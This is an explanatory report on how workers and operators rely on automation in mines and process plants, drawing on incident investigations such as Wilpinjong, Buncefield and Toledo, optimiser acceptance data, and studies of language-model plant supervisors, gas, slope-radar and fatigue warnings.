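On 27 May 2019, a trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers, with an experienced operator instructing. A manned excavator in the same area was clearing loose rock from the wall behind the dozers and piling it into a windrow to keep the machines apart. After lunch, the excavator operator, the trainee and the instructor discussed the afternoon's work but not where each dozer was. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) records that the excavator operator thought all the dozers had moved away from the northern end during the break, but one was still working in a strip there.

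At about 1.40 pm, the excavator passed the end of the windrow and entered that strip, facing away from the dozer as it reversed. A bank of excavated earth had restricted the operator's view. The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the wall, then hit it several more times as it continued towards its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, after its tracks had slipped for five seconds and the control system registered a fault. The excavator operator tried to radio for help, but the channel was busy. By the time he got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped. He was not injured.

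The trainee had been watching a second dozer and had just switched to a third, which had stopped pushing, to find the fault. The dozer that hit the excavator therefore appeared only in two small camera views at the side of the screen. The excavator did not appear on the trainee's map because a damaged sensor had disabled its tracking system. A separate camera could have shown the whole area, but nobody had reset it, and it shared a screen with another system.

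The regulator concluded that the trainee could not see where the excavator was. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the small camera views contained the necessary information, but it was easy to miss. In both accounts, the trainee got no clear warning.

The NSW Resources Regulator named the missing windrow, the blocked view, the incomplete conversation and inconsistent training among the causes. Supervisors had also failed to notice the gap in the windrow. The system had grown from one dozer in 2015 to four in 2018, but the mine had not considered in its risk assessment whether more dozers, moving more often, needed extra safeguards. In the same assessment, it had identified collision avoidance equipment as an option for manned machines but judged this not reasonably practicable. The mine fitted the excavator with such equipment after the collision.

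This looks like an omission error, but it doesn't show that the trainee trusted the dozer too much. Even a supervisor who distrusted all three machines would have had to look away from two of them to deal with a fault on the third. The excavator operator was mistaken about where the dozers were, not about how well they could avoid a collision. Divided attention, a poor display and missing information explain the accident well enough. The trainee's inexperience may have contributed too, but a single case can't show how much.

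### How much of this is over-trust?

The strongest candidate for a case of over-trust in automation is a near miss in January 2018, when a light vehicle drove across an autonomous truck's path. The vehicle came from the opposite direction and failed to give way as the truck turned right. The truck's replays revealed the near miss. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues infer over-trust because it is hard to imagine that the driver didn't notice a haul truck less than 10 metres away.

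The summary doesn't include the driver's account, so that is only a reasonable guess. The driver may have seen the truck too late and decided that stopping in the intersection would be worse, or may drive in front of manned trucks in the same way. People also misjudge ordinary haul trucks. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors in a light vehicle who saw an empty haul truck leave a single-lane area and assumed it was safe to go in. A loaded truck hit them on their way out. To show that trust in automation changes how people drive, researchers would have to find that drivers cut in front of autonomous trucks more often than manned ones in similar conditions.

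The evidence for over-trust is weaker than for the other three explanations.

| Explanation | Clearest case | Basis for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Light vehicle crossing a truck's path, January 2018 | Researchers' inference from how the driver behaved |
| Poor display | Light vehicle driver looking for the permission line, January 2015 | The summary describes the driver's search |
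| Overload | Dozer supervisor at Wilpinjong, May 2019 | Full investigation, including screen images |
| Mode confusion | Workers boarding trucks, December 2019 | Regulator's finding about what staff believed |

The driver in the first case may have relied on the truck to stop, and it did. Drivers who do this safely on dry roads may keep doing it when the roads are slippery. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that the same manoeuvre in front of a truck that was losing its grip could plausibly kill someone.

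People can also rely on automation too little. At the Northparkes mine, underground loaders sent their operators so many unimportant fault messages that the operators got used to them. At least once, an operator failed to react to a critical message.

People sometimes catch errors that automation misses. In May 2018, someone at a Western Australian mine entered an incorrect boundary for an autonomous drill, and the drill crossed a line of cones into an area where a manned drill was working. Workers saw this and called the control room, which stopped the autonomous drill about 15 metres from the manned one. The control system had the wrong boundary, so stopping the drill depended on the workers noticing it.

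The more recent cases from British Columbia are harder to classify because the official descriptions are short. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2023) describes five autonomous trucks that drove over a fallen rock that their optical detection system had missed. Staff found out only when they reviewed the video after one truck developed a steering fault. This could be an omission error, but only if someone was supposed to be checking the road independently.

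The Government of British Columbia (2023) lists another case from 2023, in which a loader operator waiting for a guide into an autonomous zone followed a supervisor who happened to be driving in. The operator may have mistaken the supervisor for the guide, which would have nothing to do with trust in a machine. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that an unauthorised vehicle entered an autonomous zone without the required protection in early 2026. The cause could be over-trust, a missed sign or a deliberate shortcut.

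### Why incident summaries can't give a rate

Incident summaries cannot be used to calculate a rate of automation bias, because they do not provide how often people showed it or how often they had the opportunity to.

Whether people relied on the automation depends on what they were thinking, which a short summary rarely records. Early accounts can also get basic facts wrong. The original summary of the December 2019 boarding incident reported that the two trucks had lost communication, but DMIRS later found that they had not. Someone who classified the incident from that summary alone would have misunderstood why the trucks stopped.

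Reliance that causes no harm mostly goes unrecorded. A driver who crosses in front of autonomous trucks every day will not appear in the database as long as the trucks keep stopping and nobody looks at the replays.

The summaries also omit the second number, how often autonomous trucks meet manned vehicles, and the rate of over-trust depends heavily on it. As an invented example, suppose that 300 autonomous trucks each meet a manned vehicle 40 times a day, or about 4.4 million times a year in total. If all 18 encroachments had happened in one such year, and over-trust had caused every one, the rate would be about 4 per million meetings. With 4 meetings per truck per day, it would be about 41 per million. The only percentage the summaries support is the share of published truck incidents that were encroachments (18 of 53, or 34 per cent), which does not measure how likely a driver is to trust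 a truck too much.

The published incidents are also a small and unrepresentative selection. Jimblebar's database contained 432 driverless truck incidents from about four years, eight times as many as the regulator's summaries covered for the whole state over more than eleven years. Trucks leaving their lanes made up 44 per cent of these Jimblebar incidents and detections of a possible collision with another machine made up 31 per cent, whereas encroachments were the largest group in the regulator's summaries. Mines have to report the more serious events, and a truck that drifts slightly out of its lane on an empty road is less likely to qualify.

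Larger incident databases don't necessarily show more about people's reliance on automation. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 reports of injuries and near misses at US mines from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment. American miners are probably still susceptible to automation bias, but to measure it, researchers have to deliberately make a machine fail and count how many people go along with the error.

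## How do plant operators work with automatic control, alarms and AI recommendations?

Electronic records from processing plants could measure reliance on automation better than mine incident reports can, because they usually show whether an operator accepted, changed or overrode a setting. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on a simulated chemical plant, notes that control systems log manual interventions but companies rarely analyse the logs. The published evidence consists mainly of accident investigations, simulations and a few figures on acceptance and usage.

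### The layers of control

A concentrator, smelter, steelworks or refinery has several layers of control, and the operator deals with whatever the automatic ones can't.

| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Holds a measurement near its target | Adjusts the gas valve of a steel furnace to keep it at the right temperature |
| Optimising control | Chooses the targets | Raises a mill's feed rate when the ore is soft |
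| Alarms | Call for the operator's attention | Sound when a tank is nearly full |
| Operator | Works out what is wrong and responds | Starts a standby pump |
| Safety shutdown | Stops equipment at a fixed limit | Closes a smelter's fuel valves when a burner goes out |

A basic control loop takes a measurement, compares it with the target and moves a valve or motor to reduce the difference. The usual formula is $u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt$, where $u$ is the correction, $e$ is the current error and the two constants set how strongly the loop reacts. The second term grows for as long as an error lasts, so the loop keeps adjusting the valve or motor until the measurement is back on target. If the sensor is wrong, the loop makes equally strong corrections in the wrong direction.

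Basic control handles normal running, and the shutdown layer responds to specified dangers. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) points out that neither works out the best response to a fault. That response may be to start the standby pump if a pump has failed, or to reduce throughput if a heat exchanger is deteriorating. The operator has to find the cause and act before the shutdown layer stops the plant.

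Plants use machine learning mostly in the optimising layer and in programs that help operators diagnose faults. Engineers usually keep it out of the shutdown layer, which has to work when everything else has failed and so needs its own sensors, logic and valves. A fixed limit is also easy to test by pushing the reading past it and checking that the valve closes, whereas nobody can test a trained model on every combination of readings it might meet.

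### One recommendation, worked through

Suppose a copper concentrator processes 3,000 tonnes of ore an hour (all numbers in this example are invented). The ore contains 0.40 per cent copper, and the plant's recovery (the share of that copper that ends up in the product) is 86 per cent. The plant therefore produces 3,000 × 0.004 × 0.86 = 10.32 tonnes of copper an hour.

Feeding the mill faster brings in more copper, but the rock spends less time there and comes out coarser, so the plant recovers a smaller share of the copper. A machine-learning model trained on past ore and mill data predicts the result at each feed rate. The software is not allowed to recommend a rate that would fill more than 32 per cent of the mill's volume.

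| Feed (tonnes an hour) | Predicted recovery | Copper (tonnes an hour) | Predicted filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (now) | 86.0% | 10.32 | 28% |
| 3,150 | 85.2% | 10.74 | 30% |
| 3,300 | 84.0% | 11.09 | 33% |

The highest rate would produce the most copper but would break the filling limit, so the software recommends 3,150. This rate would add about 0.42 tonnes of copper an hour, or 4 per cent.

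An operator can't redo the model's prediction, but can judge whether to believe it. At the new feed rate, the plant would produce less copper than before if recovery fell below 81.9 per cent. If the screen shows only the predicted recovery of 85.2 per cent, the operator can't see how much room for error there is. The move is fairly safe if the model's predictions are usually within one percentage point, but risky if they are often five points out.

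The operator also needs to see what kind of ore the model assumes is in the mill, and how old that information is. If the mine switched to harder ore an hour ago and the model doesn't have the new data, the operator should reject the recommendation even though the arithmetic is correct. The display should show mill power and filling together, because power rises as a mill fills but falls once it is too full. A drop in power could therefore mean the mill is emptying or overloaded.

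Finally, the operator needs a way to tell if the change is going wrong. Filling responds within minutes, but recovery results may take hours if the plant measures them from laboratory samples. A well-designed screen might suggest going back to 3,000 tonnes if filling passes 31 per cent.

### What changes under closed-loop control

Under closed-loop control, the software would set the feed to 3,150 itself and might recalculate every minute. At that rate it would make 1,440 decisions a day, too many for anyone to judge one by one, compared with eight for an advisory system that makes a recommendation every three hours.

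In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) argues that people often confuse control with oversight. Control means steering the process, and oversight means checking that whatever steers it works properly. An operator with an advisory system does some of both. With closed-loop control, the operator mainly decides whether the software should be running and within what limits. The 32 per cent filling limit then matters much more, because no one reviews each change before the software makes it.

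Closed-loop control can respond to every change in the ore without waiting for a busy operator. But if its model is wrong, it can move the plant far from its proper operating conditions in steps too small for anyone to question.

### Acceptance at Bagdad

In 2018, Freeport-McMoRan's Bagdad copper mine in Arizona began using a set-point model, which recommends settings for the plant's controls. McKinsey's *Inside a mining company’s AI transformation* gives a detailed account, but the consultancy helped build the model and sells similar work.

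Staff had believed that all the ore entering the mill was much the same, so they used a single recipe of allowed ranges for its 42 control settings. Sensor data suggested there were seven types of ore, each needing different settings. The team built a model called TROI to recommend settings for each type, at first every 12 hours and later every three hours.

Metallurgists had time to discuss the AI recommendations and decided which to accept. They passed these to shift supervisors and operators, who adjusted the controls. The operators mostly carried out the metallurgists' decisions. When the metallurgists rejected a recommendation, they typed in the reason. Some rejections led the team to flaws in the model, and others to faulty sensors.

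By early December 2018, the metallurgists were accepting more than 80 per cent of the recommendations. This acceptance rate shows that they used the system, but not that they could tell good advice from bad. Suppose 15 of every 100 recommendations are bad and staff accept 82. The 18 they reject could include all of the bad ones or none of them. Metallurgists at Bagdad sometimes tried settings they doubted, just to see what would happen, so accepting a recommendation did not always mean believing it.

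McKinsey also reports that the model's predictions were 96 per cent accurate, but does not say how the team measured accuracy. If it means that predictions were typically off by 4 per cent, an error of that size in the invented example would cut recovery from 85.2 to 81.8 per cent and eliminate the gain. However, a model that is wrong by the same amount at every feed rate can still pick the best rate, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular recommendation is good.

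The most important recommendation was to feed the mill faster. Staff resisted because they thought the stockpile of ore in front of the mill had to stay above a certain size. They tried the faster rate on 19 October 2018, and the mill handled it. Throughput in the last quarter of the year was 10 per cent higher than in the quarter before. The operators' experience had been limiting the plant's output, and rejecting the advice would have been disuse.

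International Mining's figures for the mine's quarterly copper output allow a rough check. Output averaged 47 million pounds in the first three quarters of 2018 and 57 million in the next four, then fell to 48 million in the last quarter of 2019. The rise can't all be credited to the model, because managers had also told staff to blast more rock, queue up trucks and run the crusher as hard as possible, and had promised that no one would be blamed for breakdowns. Changes in ore grade could explain part of both the rise and the fall.

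Freeport later introduced TROI at other sites, where it makes recommendations every one to three hours. According to McKinsey Quarterly, staff were willing to use it partly because they had helped train it. That is plausible, but people who helped build a tool may also be slow to see its faults.

### Why operators switch optimisers off

For a closed-loop system, the closest measure to an acceptance rate is the share of time that operators leave it on. Los Pelambres, a Chilean copper concentrator that treats 175,000 tonnes of ore a day, uses model-based control on its mills and on flotation, the step that separates copper minerals from waste. In *Application of process data to identify process improvement opportunities*, Yahyaei, Silva and colleagues found that the control was in use more than 90 per cent of the time on the large primary mills. They saw room for better equipment maintenance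 and sensor calibration to increase its use on flotation and on the ball mills, which grind the ore finer. The team, several of whom worked for the mine or its owner, credits the system with raising throughput by 14 per cent on average.

Their advice about sensors fits what engineers say about optimisers that fall out of use. Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* describes how instruments drift or fail, the optimiser makes worse decisions, and operators override it and eventually switch it off. Mipac, an engineering contractor that works on such systems, gives no figures on how often this happens.

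Switching off an optimiser that is running on bad data is sensible, but leaving it off after a technician has fixed the sensor is disuse. Hours of use alone don't show the difference, so operators also need to record why they switched it off, as the metallurgists at Bagdad recorded why they rejected advice.

### Buncefield: the gauge that stopped

The Buncefield fuel depot north of London exploded on 11 December 2005. The accident did not involve AI, but it shows the danger when people and several automatic safeguards depend on the same instrument.

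Tank 912 had been filling with petrol since the previous evening. At 3.05 am its gauge stopped registering the rising level, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites in Britain. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all of them used the gauge's reading, so none could sound. A separate switch should have closed the valves when the tank was too full, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Nobody had fitted one because the installers thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

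Petrol began to spill at 5.37 am. A vapour cloud spread and exploded soon after 6 am, injuring more than 40 people. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that courts later convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

The displayed level in Tank 912 stayed flat for about two and a half hours before the tank overflowed. The pipeline was delivering at least 550 cubic metres an hour, so if all of it went into the tank, about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, arrived without the displayed level changing. Anyone who compared the flow with the displayed level would have seen that something was wrong.

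The supervisors had little chance to do this. They couldn't see the pipeline's flow rate, and nobody told them when it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Their only screen could show just one tank in full at a time, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. They were also confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when to act, largely because the depot had given them no better way to keep track of the tanks. The regulators called this "working to alarms". The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week, but the supervisors don't seem to have been complacent, because they didn't really trust the equipment. They had bought a small alarm clock, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full, and one had asked for a second high-level switch.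 Some worked 84 hours in a week.

Comparing flow with level is easy to automate. The regulators write that later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the two did not match. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the depot already had a related function that compared the intended movement of fuel with the actual movement, but staff had not set it up correctly for Tank 912. An AI optimiser would not have solved the problem if it took its level readings from the same gauge.

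### Toledo: 3,712 alarms

Unlike the operators at Buncefield, who got no alarm, operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, got 3,712 alarms in 12 hours on 20 September 2022. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the incident in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

Industry guidance treats more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as an alarm flood, because one operator can't respond properly to more than that. The Toledo console averaged about 52 alarms per 10 minutes and reached 281 that evening.

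A leak in the morning had shut down part of the refinery, and the disturbance spread. At 5.41 pm, an operator trying to empty an overfull drum opened a valve that sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, to a tower that was handling only gas at the time. The tower filled and overflowed into another drum, which normally holds fuel gas. While it was filling, an operator temporarily hid the tower's two high-level alarms. Operators can do this to hide repeated alarms they already know about, but here it removed a sign of where the liquid was coming from.

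The gas drum's high-level alarm, marked as high priority, sounded at 6.10 pm. The control room did not radio the outside operators until 6.17 pm, and 55 alarms arrived in the meantime. Brothers Ben and Max Morrissey went to drain the drum and released naphtha onto the ground. It caught fire at 6.46 pm and killed them.

The most frequent alarm in the last hour or so was for high flow into the gas drum, which pointed to the source of the liquid. At one stage it sounded 22 times in a minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until after the fire. The operators probably could not take the alarm in because it sounded so often, among so many others.

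The refinery had counted the operator's response to the drum alarm as one of its safeguards, although it had no written instructions for handling liquid in the drum. In 2019, naphtha had reached the same drum by the same route, and operators had closed the valve in time, but the refinery added no automatic protection afterwards. The CSB named over-reliance on human intervention as a contributing cause, along with the alarm flood and the failure to shut the unit down.

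Average alarm rates had hidden the danger of alarm floods. The console had only about nine alarms an hour on the day before the accident, and it met the industry's monthly targets for most of 2022. The usual target allows flooding for up to 1 per cent of the time, which is about seven hours a month, and all seven can fall in one shift. The refinery now tracks alarm floods daily, and CSB reports that the refinery reviews each case in which a console passes a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

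### Language models in the control room

A language model might have helped at Toledo because it can read hundreds of alarms in seconds. *From Detection to Action* (2026) gives alarm floods as one reason to develop language-model agents for plants, which still depend heavily on operators' expertise when conditions are unforeseen. Research so far consists mostly of prototypes and simulations.

Some systems only advise. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for a nuclear research rig. It flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, and asked for more information when a situation was unclear. A simple rule would also catch a negative flow rate, but a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield is harder to detect because it shows a believable number.

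Other AI systems can change settings. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) proposes letting operators adjust machines by telling a language-model agent what they want. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) let language models supervise a simulated chemical plant by themselves. The models could change targets, switch on extra control loops or run approved procedures, but could not move valves directly. Alhazmi tested four set-ups using three models and compared them with conventional control and a short list of alarm-response rules.

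| What supervised the plant | Shutdowns in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 runs | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Conventional advanced control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Alarm-response rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Language models (range of four set-ups) | 0 to 2 | 7 to 12 | 987 to 1,058 |

The language models prevented almost all the shutdowns, but so did conventional advanced control, which also produced more. The models' main weakness was intervening unnecessarily, which they did in 40 of the 60 runs where the right response was to do nothing. In one run, intervening drained a vessel and shut down a plant that would have recovered by itself. Automatic checks had approved each step separately but missed the steps' combined effect.

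The models were much better than the rules at finding causes. The main set-up ended with the right diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 for the rules. But its first diagnosis was right in only 10 runs, so an operator who acted on it would have had the wrong diagnosis about three quarters of the time, making commission errors likely. Diagnosis would also be harder in a real plant, because Alhazmi gave the models forecasts based on the exact state of the plant and the disturbance affecting it.

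Vyas and Mercangöz tested 20 faults in another simulated plant. When nothing responded to the faults, 18 of them stopped the plant. Three of the four language models cut this to between 5 and 8 when the system checked their actions first. With the fourth and smallest model, the plant stopped 13 times without checks, 7 times when fixed rules screened the model's actions, and 15 times when a language model judged them instead. So a second language model may be a poor substitute for a check that works differently. All four models were small, and stronger ones might do better.

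Neither study included human operators. Nobody responded to the faults that led to the 18 stops, and an experienced crew would probably have prevented some of them. The results can't show whether a language model would improve on a staffed control room, or whether operators would notice its mistakes. Alhazmi suggests that when the plant stops behaving as predicted, the model should hand control to fixed safety logic or to a human operator. That operator might be taking over a plant that the model had been adjusting for hours, just when its explanation of what was happening had turned out to be wrong.

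## How do workers respond when a system warns of gas, ground movement or fatigue?

Control room operators handle plant alarms as part of their job. Warnings of gas, ground movement and fatigue also have to reach miners and drivers, who usually need to stop work or leave the area, so a false warning interrupts their work unnecessarily.

### From sensor to evacuation

The table shows a typical arrangement for each system. Thresholds and responsibilities vary between mines and countries.

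| | Underground gas monitor | Slope radar | Fatigue camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Methane in the air | Speed of a moving pit wall | Eyelids and head position |
| Example threshold | 1.5 per cent methane (US coal mines) | 1.5 mm an hour (Telfer mine, Australia) | Eyes closed for 1.5 seconds (an Australian road-freight fleet) |
| Who checks the warning | Control room staff, or a supervisor with a handheld detector | Geotechnical engineer | Reviewer who watches a video clip |
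| Who can order people to leave or stop | Supervisor, or the person in charge of emergencies | Pit supervisor, following a response plan | Dispatcher or supervisor, though drivers can also stop themselves |

Methane seeps out of coal and can explode once it makes up about 5 per cent of the air. Fixed sensors send readings to the surface, and coal-cutting machines carry their own. In US coal mines, crews have to switch off electrical equipment and improve the ventilation at 1 per cent, and nearly everyone has to leave the affected area at 1.5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the monitor on a coal-cutting machine automatically shuts off the machine's power. A supervisor can confirm a high reading with a handheld detector, but the crew should not wait for that before leaving. If an emergency puts miners in imminent danger, the person designated for that shift has to start evacuating the mine.

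Machine learning may give crews earlier warnings of gas. Medianet (2024) describes research that compared ten methods of forecasting gas levels a short time ahead. However, nobody could confirm a forecast with a handheld detector, because the gas would not be there yet.

A slope radar scans a pit wall every few minutes and can detect movements of less than a millimetre by comparing the scans. Its software calculates how fast each patch of rock is moving. Mines link these speeds to a trigger action response plan, which sets out what people must do at each level of danger. Shellam and Coggan, in *Analysis of velocity and acceleration trends using slope stability radar*, describe plans with green, orange and red levels. A geotechnical engineer, who specialises in the stability of rock and soil, checks whether the movement is real, because the weather or a working machine can also set off an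 alarm. At the highest level, the pit supervisor may have to clear everyone from below the wall.

A fatigue camera in the cab tracks the driver's eyes and head. Caterpillar's *Addressing the Risk of Operator Fatigue and Distraction* (2023) describes one that immediately alerts the driver with a sound and a vibrating seat, before anyone can check the alarm. In an Australian freight fleet, a reviewer then watched a three-second video. If it showed real fatigue, the company's dispatch centre was notified and could recommend a break or send another driver.

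### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting on a system's warnings, as when a crew leaves because the gas alarm sounds. Reliance means taking no precautions while the system is silent, as when a crew stops using its handheld detector because the fixed alarm is quiet. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) takes this distinction from earlier research on simple warning systems.

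Workers make a commission error when they comply with a false warning, and an omission error when they fail to act because they relied on a detector that missed a real danger. The commission error is often worth risking, because a crew that leaves over a faulty gas sensor loses some working time but could die if it stays after wrongly suspecting a fault.

False alarms tend to make people respond less to warnings, and missed events tend to make them less willing to treat silence as a sign of safety, though researchers still debate how separate these effects are. Relying on silence is especially dangerous when a detector misses many events. NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, reports that a car maker's driver monitor caught only about 10 per cent of severe impairment events in a test. A driver who took its silence as proof of fitness to drive would often have been wrong.

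### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a system checks for danger in 10,000 intervals, and the danger is real in 10 of them. The detector catches 95 per cent of real events (its sensitivity) and sounds in 1 per cent of the safe intervals (its false alarm rate). It will give $10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$ true warnings on average, and $9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100$ false ones. The share of warnings that are real is

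$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 99.9} \approx 9\%.$$

If the errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that a new worker's first ten warnings will all be false, so workers can begin to disregard warnings without anyone being careless.

The mine could raise the threshold so that the detector sounds only for stronger signals. The second column below shows what would happen if this cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent but also cut sensitivity to 80 per cent.

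| In 10,000 intervals | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 9.5 | 8 |
| False warnings | 100 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 9% | 44% |
| Missed events | 0.5 | 2 |

The higher threshold avoids 90 false warnings but misses 1.5 more real events, or one extra miss for every 60 false warnings avoided. If everyone always complied, the higher threshold would be the worse choice for gas explosion warnings, since 60 unnecessary evacuations are much better than one explosion with the crew still inside.

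But workers don't always act on warnings. If they acted on half the warnings at the lower threshold and 90 per cent at the higher one, they would respond to 4.75 and 7.2 real events respectively. The less sensitive detector would then protect more people. These compliance rates are invented, and a mine would need to measure its own before choosing a threshold on this basis.

The term "false alarm rate" can also mislead, because it can mean either the share of safe intervals that produce an alarm, which is 1 per cent in the example, or the share of alarms that are false, which is 91 per cent. The 33 per cent that NRMA gives for the car monitor is probably the share of alarms that were false, because hardly anyone would tolerate a system that sounded during a third of safe driving.

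### What a threshold costs at Telfer

When mines set slope radar alarms, a lower threshold gives more notice of a collapse but can cause more unwanted alarms. In *Slope stability radar alarm threshold validation at Telfer gold mine*, Saunders, Nicoll and Christensen (2016) applied different thresholds to radar records from about a dozen past collapses in Western Australia. The mine had already tried an alarm at 1 mm of slope movement an hour, but noise in the data caused frequent unwanted alarms. A threshold of 2 mm an hour gave 2.7 hours' notice on average and, in at least one case, none. At 1.5 mm an hour, the average was about 7 hours and the shortest notice was 1 hour 24 minutes. The team considered less than an hour too short to pass on the warning and get everyone out safely.

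Measuring movement over a longer period can reduce false alarms without raising the speed threshold. An alarm for 4 mm of movement in four hours represents the same average speed as one for 1 mm in an hour, but the longer period smooths out much of the noise. The four-hour alarm gave 6.3 hours' notice on average, though only 49 minutes before one very small rockfall.

This study is better evidence about warning time than about false alarms. Saunders and colleagues, who worked for the radar's maker and the mine's owner, tested the thresholds on walls that had collapsed. They would also have needed to count alarms on walls that stayed up to find out how often a threshold of 1.5 mm an hour would give a false alarm. Shellam and Coggan point out that mines without their own collapse records often use arbitrary thresholds or borrow them from other sites, and that movement above a threshold isn't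 always dangerous.

False alarms are expensive because a mine may have to stop digging valuable ore. Carlà, Farina and colleagues, in *On the monitoring and early-warning of brittle slope failures*, therefore want warnings that give enough notice with as few false alarms as possible. Saunders and colleagues suggest that mining could sometimes continue below a moving wall if an engineer watched the data continuously and kept updating a forecast of when the wall would collapse. This could be risky, because even the best forecasting method they tested could be wrong by several hours, and some walls collapsed up to three hours before the predicted time.

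A wall that slows down isn't necessarily safe either. Two days before a 35,000-tonne collapse at Telfer in January 2015, the wall's movement sped up to 20 mm a day, probably because an excavator was removing broken rock near its base. The movement slowed when the digging stopped. Twelve hours before the collapse, the excavator was working below the wall again, and the movement sped up to about 59 mm a day. Treating the slowdown as an all-clear would have meant relying too much on the radar.

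### Do people trust a gas warning from AI?

Owusu-Tweneboah, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of System Type and Information on Miners’ Decisions and Trust*, tested whether people respond differently when a gas warning comes from AI. In July 2024, they recruited 200 people online and asked them to imagine they worked in an underground mine. None were miners, but the researchers used quotas to match the sex, age and education of US miners.

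The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Each group read that either a person or an AI system was monitoring the gas, and received either a little or a lot of information about the system. Everyone then got an alert about a gas leak still below the limit. A later alert reported that the gas had passed the limit and explained what to do. After each alert, participants rated how safe they felt and how much they trusted the system.

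Whether the monitor was a person or AI made no detectable difference to ratings (p = 0.957). People who had received more information gave higher ratings (p = 0.031), but the effect was small, explaining about 2.4 per cent of the variation. Older participants also gave higher ratings.

Owusu-Tweneboah and colleagues conclude that the amount of information affected both trust and decisions. Their evidence is stronger for the effect on trust, because their main test used one score averaged from 12 questions about safety and trust. That score does not show how many more people would have left the mine.

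The scenario also included no false alarms. More information made participants trust the system more, but this helps only if the system is reliable. A useful next experiment would include some false warnings and test whether extra information, such as readings from neighbouring sensors, helps real miners tell true warnings from false ones.

### The case for fatigue cameras

The main argument for fatigue monitoring is that tired people often judge their own fatigue poorly. The review *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* reports that many employees can't reliably report fatigue without a formal assessment tool, even after training. *Self-perceptual blindness to mental fatigue in mining workers* compared self-ratings with two-minute reaction tests for more than 12,000 workers at 61 Chilean mine sites and, as its title indicates, found that workers can fail to notice their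 own mental fatigue.

*Reframing fatigue in mining* (Green, Bentley and Blackwood, 2026) cites figures showing that fatigue contributes to 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of reportable incidents in Australian mining. The true share is probably higher because mines under-report it. About 80 per cent of these incidents involve vehicles. After a dump truck collision at a New South Wales coal mine, NSW Resources' *Investigation report Bulga open cut dump truck collision* recommended real-time fatigue monitoring, roster reviews and encouraging workers to report their own fatigue.

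The Australian freight fleet provides some of the best evidence that monitoring can work. At first, its cameras recorded fatigue without alerting anyone. Fatigue events per hour of driving fell by 66 per cent when alarms sounded in the cab, and were 94 per cent below the original rate when the company was also told about confirmed events. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what people do after an alarm.

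The comparison covered road trucks at a company that already had a strong safety programme. It counted fatigue events, not crashes, and used the same cameras to detect them, so the total would also have fallen if drivers had learned to avoid setting off the cameras.

Even an inaccurate warning may change how people drive. *The impact of heart rate-based drowsiness monitoring on adverse driving events* tested a device that caught only about 6 per cent of the events it was supposed to detect. Harsh braking still fell by about half when its warnings were on. The warnings may have reminded drivers to take care, but that effect could fade as drivers got used to them.

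### Why drivers object

*The Experience and Management of Fatigue* (Drews, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) reports on eight focus groups with just over 40 haul truck drivers at two US mines. Drivers called the fatigue-monitoring camera a "spy cam" and complained that it gave many false alarms. It could mistake a glance at a side mirror for fatigue, so some drivers avoided looking at their mirrors, even though this meant seeing less of what was around their trucks.

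Some drivers wore a cap that measured brain activity. They called it a "joke cap", and one said he had slept for 20 minutes with it on without setting off an alarm. Some said they would accept a monitor that actually alerted them to a microsleep, a brief and involuntary lapse into sleep.

Lee (2022), in *Exploring Fatigue Management of Haul Truck Drivers Through a Socio-Technical Perspective*, asked 302 drivers at four mines to rank fatigue monitoring options. Of these drivers, 146 ranked no monitoring first, 63 ranked wrist-worn sleep trackers first and 23 ranked cameras first. Cameras came last for 144 drivers. But 233 of the drivers worked at one mine, so the result may mostly reflect how that mine used its equipment. Lee also met a fairly new driver who didn't mind the camera as long as it worked.

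Privacy and discipline matter as well as accuracy. The drivers in the focus groups didn't know who reviewed the videos or when a fatigue event could get them punished. Coal Age quotes an industry speaker who rejected rumours that a certain number of alarms leads to dismissal, and who said the systems were never meant for discipline. That may be true of the designers' intentions, but it doesn't stop a mine's managers from using the systems that way. Clear rules about who sees the video, how long the company keeps it and what it can be used for would be more reassuring. The speaker also advised mines to explain such policies before introducing the technology.

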